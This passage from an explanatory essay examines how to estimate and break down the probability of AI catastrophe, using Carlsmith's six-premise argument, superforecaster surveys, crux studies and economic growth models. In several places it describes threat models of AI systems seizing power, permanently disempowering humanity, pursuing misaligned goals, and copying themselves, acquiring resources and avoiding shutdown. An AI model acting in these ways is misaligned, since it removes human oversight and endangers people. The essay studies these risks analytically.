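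Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way make some or all of three mistakes. They use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even if they know to use conditional ones, they underestimate how much several surprises in a row would change their minds. They forget that an outcome may come about in other ways. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so adding stages lowers the total whatever the subject. He advises against using the method at all.

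Soares applies the charge to Carlsmith. If people give each step a probability of around one half because they want to seem reasonably uncertain, the product for *n* steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspects that the format produced much of the result. His own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises then multiplied to 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy.

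That drop is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. If the format affects both men's estimates about equally, most of their disagreement is therefore about the premises, as Carlsmith maintains. His three-premise and six-premise versions both give about 5%, but this is weak evidence for his view because he tried to make them consistent.

Carlsmith's broader reply is that some claims do require several things to happen. His example is the prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. Estimating such a claim's probability all at once can hide how much it requires. If a hidden factor connects the steps, he would make it a separate premise. That factor might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner in the case of Silver's forecast, and might be whether progress is fast in the case of AI. He says it takes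 "discriminating taste" to divide an argument in the right places.

The product of the six premises covers only one route to catastrophe, so it is a minimum for the total probability. In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith doubts that cases in which one of his premises is false make up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, leaving them out could roughly halve the estimate, but could not reduce it from 77% to 5%.

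Yudkowsky also attacked the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answers that he did use conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, he considered it fairly unlikely that simulating a person would be too expensive, because anyone who got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He admits that a series of surprises is hard to imagine fully, but defends the method because businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase.

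Businesses, though, can measure the conditional probability by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Their success shows that the arithmetic works, but not that people can estimate conditional probabilities for events that have never happened.

Forecasters' experience is closer to the case of AI. A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft says that better forecasters often break questions into steps, although he didn't remember using more than four himself. He thinks the steps help because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as wars. So in some subjects, a method that lowers estimates may correct a bias rather than create one. Silver's forecast is also only one case. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver concedes that 2% was too low but thinks that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.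 Six stages at about 70% each would have given 12%, so he could have kept the method and changed the numbers.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the opposite format, a list of many ways in which an event could happen, can make the event look too likely. Six routes with a 20% chance each give a 74% chance of at least one if they are independent, but only 20% if they all depend on the same thing. Soares shows that multiplying the probabilities of required conditions can just as easily lead to a pessimistic conclusion. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent about safety. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that survival may not require all three. It is right to ask whether every condition on such a list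 is necessary, and answering that takes knowledge of how the conditions fit together.

### When the product and the direct estimate disagree

The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, against about 0.2% for the product of their medians. The medians even imply a probability of only 0.5% that AI disempowers humanity, which is half the direct estimate for a catastrophe that requires disempowerment. It is tempting to see this as the multiple-stage fallacy at work. But medians need not multiply consistently, even if every forecaster does. Here are three imaginary forecasters and two premises:

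| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Each forecaster multiplies correctly, but the product of the two medians is 4%, while the median of the totals is 18%. The separate medians don't reflect that Ann and Ben reach the same total by being pessimistic about different premises. Averages have a similar problem. The average answers multiply to about 19%, while the average total is about 13%.

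The product of the medians for the premises can be higher or lower than the median total. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also includes the forecasters' initial answers, from September 2022, when the medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%. By May 2023, the product was lower than the median total. The two May figures alone are not enough to tell whether individual forecasters were inconsistent or the inconsistency came from taking medians.

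### Ways to find out about dependence

One way to deal with dependence is to ask for conditional forecasts in sequence. Carlsmith's reviewers each worked through such a sequence alone, using a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that asked for rough probabilities. A panel of specialists could instead divide the work. An AI researcher would answer the technical questions, then describe the resulting world to an economist and a political scientist. Somebody would have to decide what goes into that description, because specialists given too little detail will each imagine a different world, while too much detail will restrict them to one of the many ways in which the earlier premises could come true.

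The specialists also have to mean the same thing by their terms. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AI of the kind Carlsmith describes will be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ and is unsure whether this justifies such a large gap. A specialist estimating a later step would be answering a different conditional question depending on which definition they used.

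Shared scenarios go further by giving every specialist the same assumptions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. Assuming the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming people took practical steps to reduce the risks, they put only five above 10%. These outcomes are far less severe than human extinction, but the scenarios make clear what each estimate assumes about efforts to reduce the risks.

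Separate estimates for each risk don't show how the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Calculating an overall probability from scenarios also requires estimating how likely each one is. Scenarios solve the problem of dependence only if they differ in the factor that connects the answers. Dividing the future into "hard" and "easy" worlds works in the example with three events, but dividing it by who wins the next election would leave the error almost unchanged.

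A Bayesian network represents the connections between subquestions as a diagram, in which each point is a subquestion and arrows run from causes to effects. Each point has a table giving its probability for each combination of outcomes for its direct causes. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in a related way, using software that can also accept probabilities. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the model included Carlsmith's argument, estimates based on broader comparisons, and a way of weighting the two.

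The difficulty is that a network can require many probabilities. Carlsmith needed only six, because he followed the single path on which every premise is true. A network that also covers the other paths requires up to 63 for six yes-or-no subquestions, because the sixth alone can require one for each of the 32 possible combinations of earlier answers. Leaving out arrows between subquestions reduces the number, and if no subquestion has more than two direct causes, 19 are enough. But each missing arrow is a claim that the answer to one subquestion makes no direct difference to the answer to another. When the two subquestions belong to different disciplines, a specialist in either may be unable to judge that claim.

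Kemp-Benedict (2008) offers a shortcut in *Elicitation Techniques for Bayesian Network Models*. Experts judge how far each cause would move an outcome from its normal state, and the method generates the probability table from their answers. This suits a river or a farm better than a world with very powerful AI, which has no familiar normal state. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that networks make dependence explicit and let people update estimates as evidence arrives, but that large ones are hard to compute and experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

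The MTAIR team had not yet asked outside experts for numbers when it published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. It was still testing a method in which people sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices, to find out whether they understood the concepts in the same way. The team also expected some answers to change the model's diagram. An expert on computer hardware might say that progress depends on economic growth, which itself depends on AI. The person who maintains the model would then have to add an arrow and ask an economist new questions.

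The simplest safeguard is to estimate the total directly at the end and compare it with the product. The superforecasters' questionnaire asked them to do this and to say which was higher. In the first round, one superforecaster's answers to the six premises multiplied to about 0.4%, but their direct estimate was 15%. They may have doubted the premises, had other routes to catastrophe in mind or misread a question. Neither method guarantees the right number, so to decide between the two, someone has to go back through the premises with the forecaster and find the one that doesn't fit.

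## Whether one subquestion decides the whole

If every subquestion but one is nearly settled, or makes little difference to the total, a specialist in the remaining one is in effect an expert on the whole question. For example, whether a rocket will launch today is a question about engineering, medicine and meteorology. But if engineers have approved the rocket and doctors the crew, only the weather is in doubt, and the weather forecaster can answer the question as well as anyone. The collapse argument is that the question of AI catastrophe might similarly collapse into one of its parts.

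### When the collapse argument works

Here, a subquestion is settled when well-informed people agree on its probability, even if that probability is far from 0 or 1. If the launch also depended on a coin toss, the weather forecaster could halve the chance of good weather and still have the right answer. But the other subquestions must stay settled however the open one is answered. If frost can stiffen a seal in the rocket, a forecast of frost reopens the engineering question, which a meteorologist can't answer.

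The open subquestion must also belong to a single domain, which rules out Carlsmith's third premise, and somebody must be an expert on it. If nobody can predict the weather at the launch site, the forecaster is not an expert on the launch, even when the weather is the only thing in doubt.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe a scenario in which one subquestion does decide the whole. In it, AI that does every economically valuable task better than people has a 95% chance of arriving. If it arrives, it is certain to take over and to have goals that conflict with human flourishing. The probability of catastrophe is then also 95%, and the only open subquestion is whether the technology arrives, so people who forecast AI progress would be the experts on AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers themselves to illustrate Yudkowsky's position.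 Someone who doubts that a takeover is certain, or that the AI's goals are sure to be bad, has no reason to accept that the technology's arrival alone decides the question.

### Driving the estimate and driving the disagreement

A subquestion can have a large effect on people's estimates without explaining why they disagree. If two people both give a premise a 5% chance, each of their totals is a twentieth of what it would be if they were certain of the premise, but the difference between their totals comes from something else. A specialist on that premise might change both estimates without bringing them closer together.

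Carlsmith gave his lowest probability, 40%, to both the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, and the fifth, on permanent disempowerment. Each makes his total 2.5 times lower than it would be if that premise were certain, so the difficulty of alignment affects his estimate as much as any other premise does. But it does not explain why his estimate is higher than the superforecasters'.

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians. Dividing his figure for each premise by theirs gives six ratios, which also multiply to about 25. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each premise can be given a share of the gap. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the logarithm of 8 (2 × 2 × 2) is 3. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm.

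| Premise | Carlsmith's figure divided by the superforecasters' | Doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, planning AI is feasible | 0.81 | −0.30 | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 0.89 | −0.17 | −4% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 0.69 | −0.54 | −12% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 2.6 | 1.38 | 30% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 8 | 3.00 | 65% |
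| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 2.4 | 1.25 | 27% |
| All six | 24.6 | 4.62 | 100% |

The product of Carlsmith's figures for the last three premises is 49 times the superforecasters'. Including the first three halves that ratio, because he was more optimistic on those. Disagreement about the third premise, that alignment is hard, therefore doesn't explain the gap. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' figure for it, his total would rise from about 5% to about 7%, further from theirs. If an alignment researcher persuaded both sides to accept the same figure, whatever it was, Carlsmith's total would be 36 times the superforecasters' instead of 25.

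Percentage points are a less stable measure because the drop depends on the order in which the figures are replaced. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment with the superforecasters' lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%, a drop of 4.5 points. Replacing it after the other five figures lowers the total from 1.7% to 0.2%, a drop of 1.5 points. The total becomes eight times smaller in both cases.

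The table breaks down only the gap between the two products. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's total, and nobody can divide that smaller gap among the premises, because a direct estimate doesn't include a probability for each one. Beliefs about alignment can also affect the later premises. Someone who expects misaligned systems to be good at deceiving people has reason to assign disempowerment a higher probability. An alignment researcher may therefore have more to contribute to this disagreement than the third row suggests.

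### An attempt to find the crux

A crux is a subquestion whose answer would substantially change someone's overall estimate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to look for cruxes. This followed up a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either group changing the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

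The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It had 22 participants. The eleven in the "concerned" group were all specialists. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

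They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems permanently ruled a large and prosperous human population would not count, although it could satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise.

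The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not always because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

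In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ranked possible cruxes by value of information, which measures how much a person can expect their estimate to change when they learn the answer to a question. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by probability, must still be 25%, because anyone who expects to end up with a lower estimate should lower it now. But the estimate moves by 18.8 points in one case and 4.7 in the other, or 7.5 points on average. An event that would change someone's mind completely has little value of information if it is extremely unlikely.

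The researchers compared each question with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On their scale, which does not use percentage points, a question like the one in the example is roughly 5–10% as informative as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least this informative.

A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before, if the answer moves both their estimates in the same direction by the same amount. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which measures how much an answer would change the difference between two people's estimates.

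The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics, who were seldom persuaded by theoretical arguments, would take such a finding seriously. Without one, the concerned group would be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

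That is very little, but the researchers mostly looked for events that people could observe by 2030. They did not test whether the gap would close if everyone knew what goals highly capable AI systems would have. The effects of the cruxes also can't simply be added up, because the researchers did not ask how the answers depend on one another. Twenty cruxes that each closed 5% of the gap might together close much less than all of it.

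The participants' longer-term forecasts show more clearly where they disagreed. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They differed on how long it would take AI to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how difficult it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

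No single specialist could settle all four of these disagreements. The two groups would also consult different specialists, since the concerned group's top cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. For both groups, another highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is useful evidence only if the peers know something, so it leaves the peers with the problem of finding an expert.

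### Cruxes that are themselves composite

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for cruxes in a different way. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each which reasonably likely events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

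Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But even the best interview question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual, was only about 6% as informative as knowing whether extinction would happen. The next best, at about 4%, was whether AI would take basic freedoms from part of a country's population, for example by freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting. The best question from the websites scored 0.28%.

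The crux that these forecasters found most informative already combines several subquestions. Whether AI kills many people depends partly on technology, and whether the response fails depends on governments. Nobody could predict the answer from within one field, so this crux can't make one kind of specialist an expert on the whole question.

The study is weak evidence about what matters to people in general. Only eight people rated most of the questions. They were relatively sceptical about AI risk and often had to judge very small probabilities quickly. The specialists were all highly concerned and seemed to care more than the superforecasters about questions on advanced capabilities and alignment. With so few people, it is impossible to separate the effect of being a specialist from the effect of being worried.

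### The pace of AI progress and its effects

A larger survey on a less extreme subject separated beliefs about how fast AI will improve from beliefs about what effects it will have. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, including growth, the share of adults in the labour force and the concentration of wealth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

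Respondents forecast each outcome overall, then under each of three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also estimated how likely each scenario was.

The researchers then used a variance decomposition. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The variance of all the forecasts equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' means.

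Suppose Dana and Eric both think slow and rapid AI progress are equally likely. Dana expects annual growth of 1% if progress is slow and 2% if it is rapid, while Eric expects 4% and 5%. Their average forecast is 2.5% in the slow scenario and 3.5% in the rapid one. Each average is half a point from the overall average of 3%, so the variance between scenarios is 0.5², or 0.25. Within each scenario, Dana and Eric are both 1.5 points from the average, so the variance is 1.5², or 2.25. The difference between scenarios therefore accounts for a tenth of the total variance of 2.5. If Dana and Eric learned how fast AI would improve, their forecasts would still be three points apart.

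The real forecasts follow this pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the study that attributes only 5.2% of the variance to differences between scenarios. The other 95% includes each respondent's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between respondents, because they gave ranges as well as single numbers. For the experts' forecasts of growth in 2050, about 69% of the variance is individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and about 26% is disagreement between experts about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about which scenario is likely contributes only about 0.3%.

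Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. They contrast this with Cunningham's (2025) view that the main disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. But their scenarios stop in 2030. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about how much it will improve over the following twenty years, and the decomposition counts any resulting difference in their 2050 forecasts as a difference about effects. This matters less for the 2030 forecasts, where the scenarios also account for only about 5% of the variance in growth.

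Even if the effects of capable AI decide the answer, and economists study those effects, it does not follow that any economist knows the answer. The differences between economists and people who work on AI are small compared with the differences within each group. Economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 is 3.5% a year, even in the rapid scenario. Growiec and Prettner, who are also economists, think growth could approach 20–30% a year once AI can do all human work, though this assumes more capable AI than the rapid scenario does.

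The survey had no question about catastrophe, but its result resembles the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, which is also mainly about what would follow from capable AI.

### How the division of the question creates a decisive part

Permanent disempowerment accounts for 65% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters partly because it is a single premise. Someone could divide it into three steps: AI systems gain control of important institutions, they extend that control to the whole world, and people never regain it. If Carlsmith's figure were twice the superforecasters' at each step, the ratios would still multiply to 8, but each step would account for less of the gap than the fourth premise, which has a ratio of 2.6.

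Merging premises has the opposite effect. Carlsmith's last three can be merged into the question of whether there will be an existential catastrophe, given that people have strong reasons to build dangerous systems and safe ones are much harder to make. That single subquestion then accounts for more than the whole gap. But merging the premises changes nothing about AI or anyone's beliefs, and the decisive subquestion now requires knowledge of politics, security and ethics, so the result only appears to support the collapse argument.

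A more thorough change is to start from survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
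- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals.

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail, so by the chain rule the probability of destruction is the product of each safeguard's probability of failing given that the previous ones failed. Someone who gives every safeguard a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. The second probability is 6,561 times the first, and each safeguard contributes the same factor of 9, so no single one decides the disagreement. Their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ only by a factor of about 3. How large a disagreement looks can therefore depend on whether someone compares the chances of destruction or of survival.

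Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also imagine an "alignment fan", who has most faith in alignment and gets a 22% chance of destruction, and a "cultural plateau fan", who has most faith in a ban and gets 48%. The cultural plateau fan's probability of failure is 1.6 times the alignment fan's for alignment, 1.5 times for oversight and 1.06 times for the technical plateau. For the ban, it is 0.88 times, which slightly narrows the gap. Alignment contributes most to this disagreement, but not to the one between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

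The characters are imaginary. How the question is divided also affects which specialists seem important. In this scheme, a political scientist can address a separate subquestion about whether the world will ban dangerous research. Carlsmith's argument has no premise about a ban. Someone who expects one would have to lower the probability that companies have strong incentives to build such systems, or that the systems cause great damage, and the reason might not be obvious.

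Growiec and Prettner divide the question into four parts in another way. They ask whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are misaligned from the start and, if they are not, whether it fails to correct them when circumstances change. They call an AI that does correct its goals corrigible. Either kind of failure is enough for catastrophe after a takeover, so with *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the four probabilities, the total is:

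*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

The brackets show how one subquestion can make another irrelevant. If misalignment is certain, *p*₃ is 1 and the value of *p*₄ makes no difference. Growiec and Prettner made up scenarios to illustrate public figures' estimates, and three of these scenarios have similar totals but very different probabilities for the subquestions. The last column shows what the total would be if a takeover were certain.

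| Scenario | Arrival | Takeover | Misaligned | Not corrigible | Total | Total if takeover is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |

A specialist who showed that a takeover was inevitable would more than triple the overall probability in "Machines of Loving Grace" but add only four percentage points in "Grok Will Know Better", where most of the reassurance comes from confidence in alignment. People who give almost the same overall probability can therefore need to consult different specialists.

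Growiec and Prettner give competition as one of the main reasons to expect an AI takeover, because firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't. Economists therefore have a large part in answering the question. But an economist who claimed that economics decides the whole question would also have to judge how likely AI is to be aligned and corrigible, which economics does not teach.

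## How far an objection to one part should move the total

A specialist who cannot answer the whole question may still be right about part of it, and the overall estimate should then change. Working out how much requires arithmetic, as well as judgment about how far to trust the specialist and what else the objection affects.

### Revising one premise

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking AI which has already caused $1 trillion of damage will go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He gave this a 40% chance. Suppose a scholar of international security thinks 5% is more realistic. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers could respond to this objection in five steps.

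1. Find the premise that the objection concerns. "AI will never take over" could express doubt about any of the first five premises, so the scholar has to assume that the first four are true and then give a number.
2. Decide how much weight the scholar deserves on this premise. A security scholar knows how states defend themselves but perhaps not what the AI systems could do, so half the weight might be reasonable.
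3. Revise the premise. Half of 40% plus half of 5% is 22.5%.
4. Check whether the scholar's reasons also change other premises.
5. Multiply again. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.9%.

The premise's probability and the total both fall by 44%. In a single chain, an objection changes the total by the same percentage as the premise it targets, wherever that premise comes in the chain.

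The second and third steps involve choices. Instead of taking an ordinary average of 40% and 5%, some people prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 2 to 3 (40%) and 1 to 19 (5%) then give about 16%, and the total becomes 2.0%. If the 40% already allowed for what security scholars tend to think, another such scholar's opinion should move it less, because some of that opinion has already been counted.

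The fourth step requires the scholar's reasons as well as the number. If the scholar expects governments to react forcefully to the first serious accidents, $1 trillion of damage also becomes less likely, and lowering the fourth premise from 65% to 50% makes the total 2.2%. If the scholar instead thinks AI systems will always be easy to contain, companies would have less to fear from deploying flawed ones, so the fourth premise might rise to 75%, which makes the total 3.3%.

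### More than one route

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his six premises, but his estimate would still leave out misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two main pathways to extinction in the literature. In one, accidents or malicious people cause the disaster, for example when a small group uses AI to design a pathogen. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

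Suppose the two pathways are independent and each has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If an objection halves the chance that AI systems pursue harmful goals to the point of catastrophe, the total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.975, or about 7.4%, a drop of only about a quarter. Even if the objection ruled out that pathway entirely, the total would still be 5%.

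An objection to something both routes require has a larger effect. If AI progress stalls, malicious groups get less help and AI systems have less power to seize. Halving the probability of each route lowers the total to 4.9%, almost exactly half its original value.

### Refuting an argument

Many objections are to an argument for a premise, not to the premise itself. Carlsmith discusses an analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees would have been wise to be careful about building humans, so perhaps humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. He calls this argument "far from airtight", since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape AI. But he has other reasons for thinking that safe AI may be hard to build, such as that developers select systems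 for their measured behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. Someone who rejects the analogy should lower the premise's probability only to the level that the other reasons support.

An objection can also show that the premises divide the question in the wrong place. The fourth premise requires AI systems to cause great damage before they disempower humanity, but Carlsmith accepts that they might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. If people could lose control this way without a costly accident first, the premises leave out an important path to disempowerment. Deleting the 65% from the product would not fix this, because the 40% for the next premise is conditional on the damage having happened. Someone would have to redraw the premises and estimate them again, and the total might rise.

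Reassuring arguments can fail too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for allowing for this, where X is the catastrophe and A means that an argument about it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic error rate. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction.

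The formula also shows why refuting an argument for danger is not evidence of safety. Suppose someone gives such an argument a 50% chance of being sound, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 8% if it is sound and 2% if it isn't. Their total is 5%. Refuting the argument lowers this to 2%. To go below 2%, they need a positive reason to think AI is safe, such as evidence that a particular safeguard works.

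If an argument puts the risk at 0.01%, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the estimate should be about 0.5%. Ord and colleagues point out that this correction matters mainly when the original probability is very low. A small chance of error makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10%. The correction also lowers very high probabilities, so it applies just as much to Yampolskiy's 99%.

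### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

People who work on AI often predict that it will make the economy grow by 10% a year or more, and most economists disagree. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential. The tasks that improve slowly are "weak links" that hold back the rest. How much they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is one half and there are two tasks, with outputs *a* and *b*, their formula becomes:

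total output = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

When *a* and *b* are both 2, total output is 1. If AI makes the first task a thousand times more productive, *a* rises to 2,000, but total output only doubles. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Even if the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth doesn't explode until around 2060.

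In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and find 4–5% more reasonable. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Which premise this objection affects depends on why an economist expects slow growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between forecasts largely to economists not expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Economists who don't expect AGI doubt Carlsmith's first premise, but Moll and Imas do not. That premise requires AI to outperform people at some tasks that bring power, which it can do even while other tasks hold back the economy. Growth of 4–5% would still give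 companies strong reasons to build such systems.

The objection mainly affects the fifth premise, permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith lists automated factories, robots and new technology among the things that could help AI systems gain power, and notes that developing technology can require laboratories, workers and time. If weak links delay these developments, people have more time to notice and correct failures. Princeton (2026), summarizing Jones and Tonetti's work, suggests that humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks.

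The best reply comes from Jones, one of the same economists. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can badly harm the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires, among other things, that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. Slow growth could therefore be a sign that AI is doing harm. Jones also says in slides for a talk that spending $100 billion on AI safety, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify.

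Another reply is that AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on GDP. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, which might compress years of progress into months. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this because it has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, with no separate stock for AI. The model also doesn't let innovators concentrate on the tasks that are holding up growth. The choice of model matters a great deal. In the model that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

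Suppose someone accepts both the economists' objection and Jones's reply. They start with Carlsmith's 5.1% for power-seeking AI and an invented 5% for misuse, which gives a total of 9.9% if the two are independent. They then halve the probability of the fifth premise and raise misuse to 6%. The total falls by about 15%, to 8.4%, although the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI has halved.

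### Doubts about whether current systems can become agents

Some AI researchers doubt that current methods can produce the kind of agent Carlsmith describes, which is an objection to his first premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes LeCun's view that large language models cannot reach AGI. It also quotes François Chollet, who expects larger deep-learning systems to automate more and more work without ever reaching AGI.

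But the objection is to one method, and the premise covers any method that works by 2070. Suppose someone gives the premise 65% because they see a 50% chance that current methods are enough and, if they aren't, a 30% chance that other methods will be. If LeCun is completely right about language models, the premise falls to 30% and Carlsmith's total falls to 2.4%, a little under half its original value. The premise also requires less than AGI, so it could still be true even if Chollet is right about AGI.

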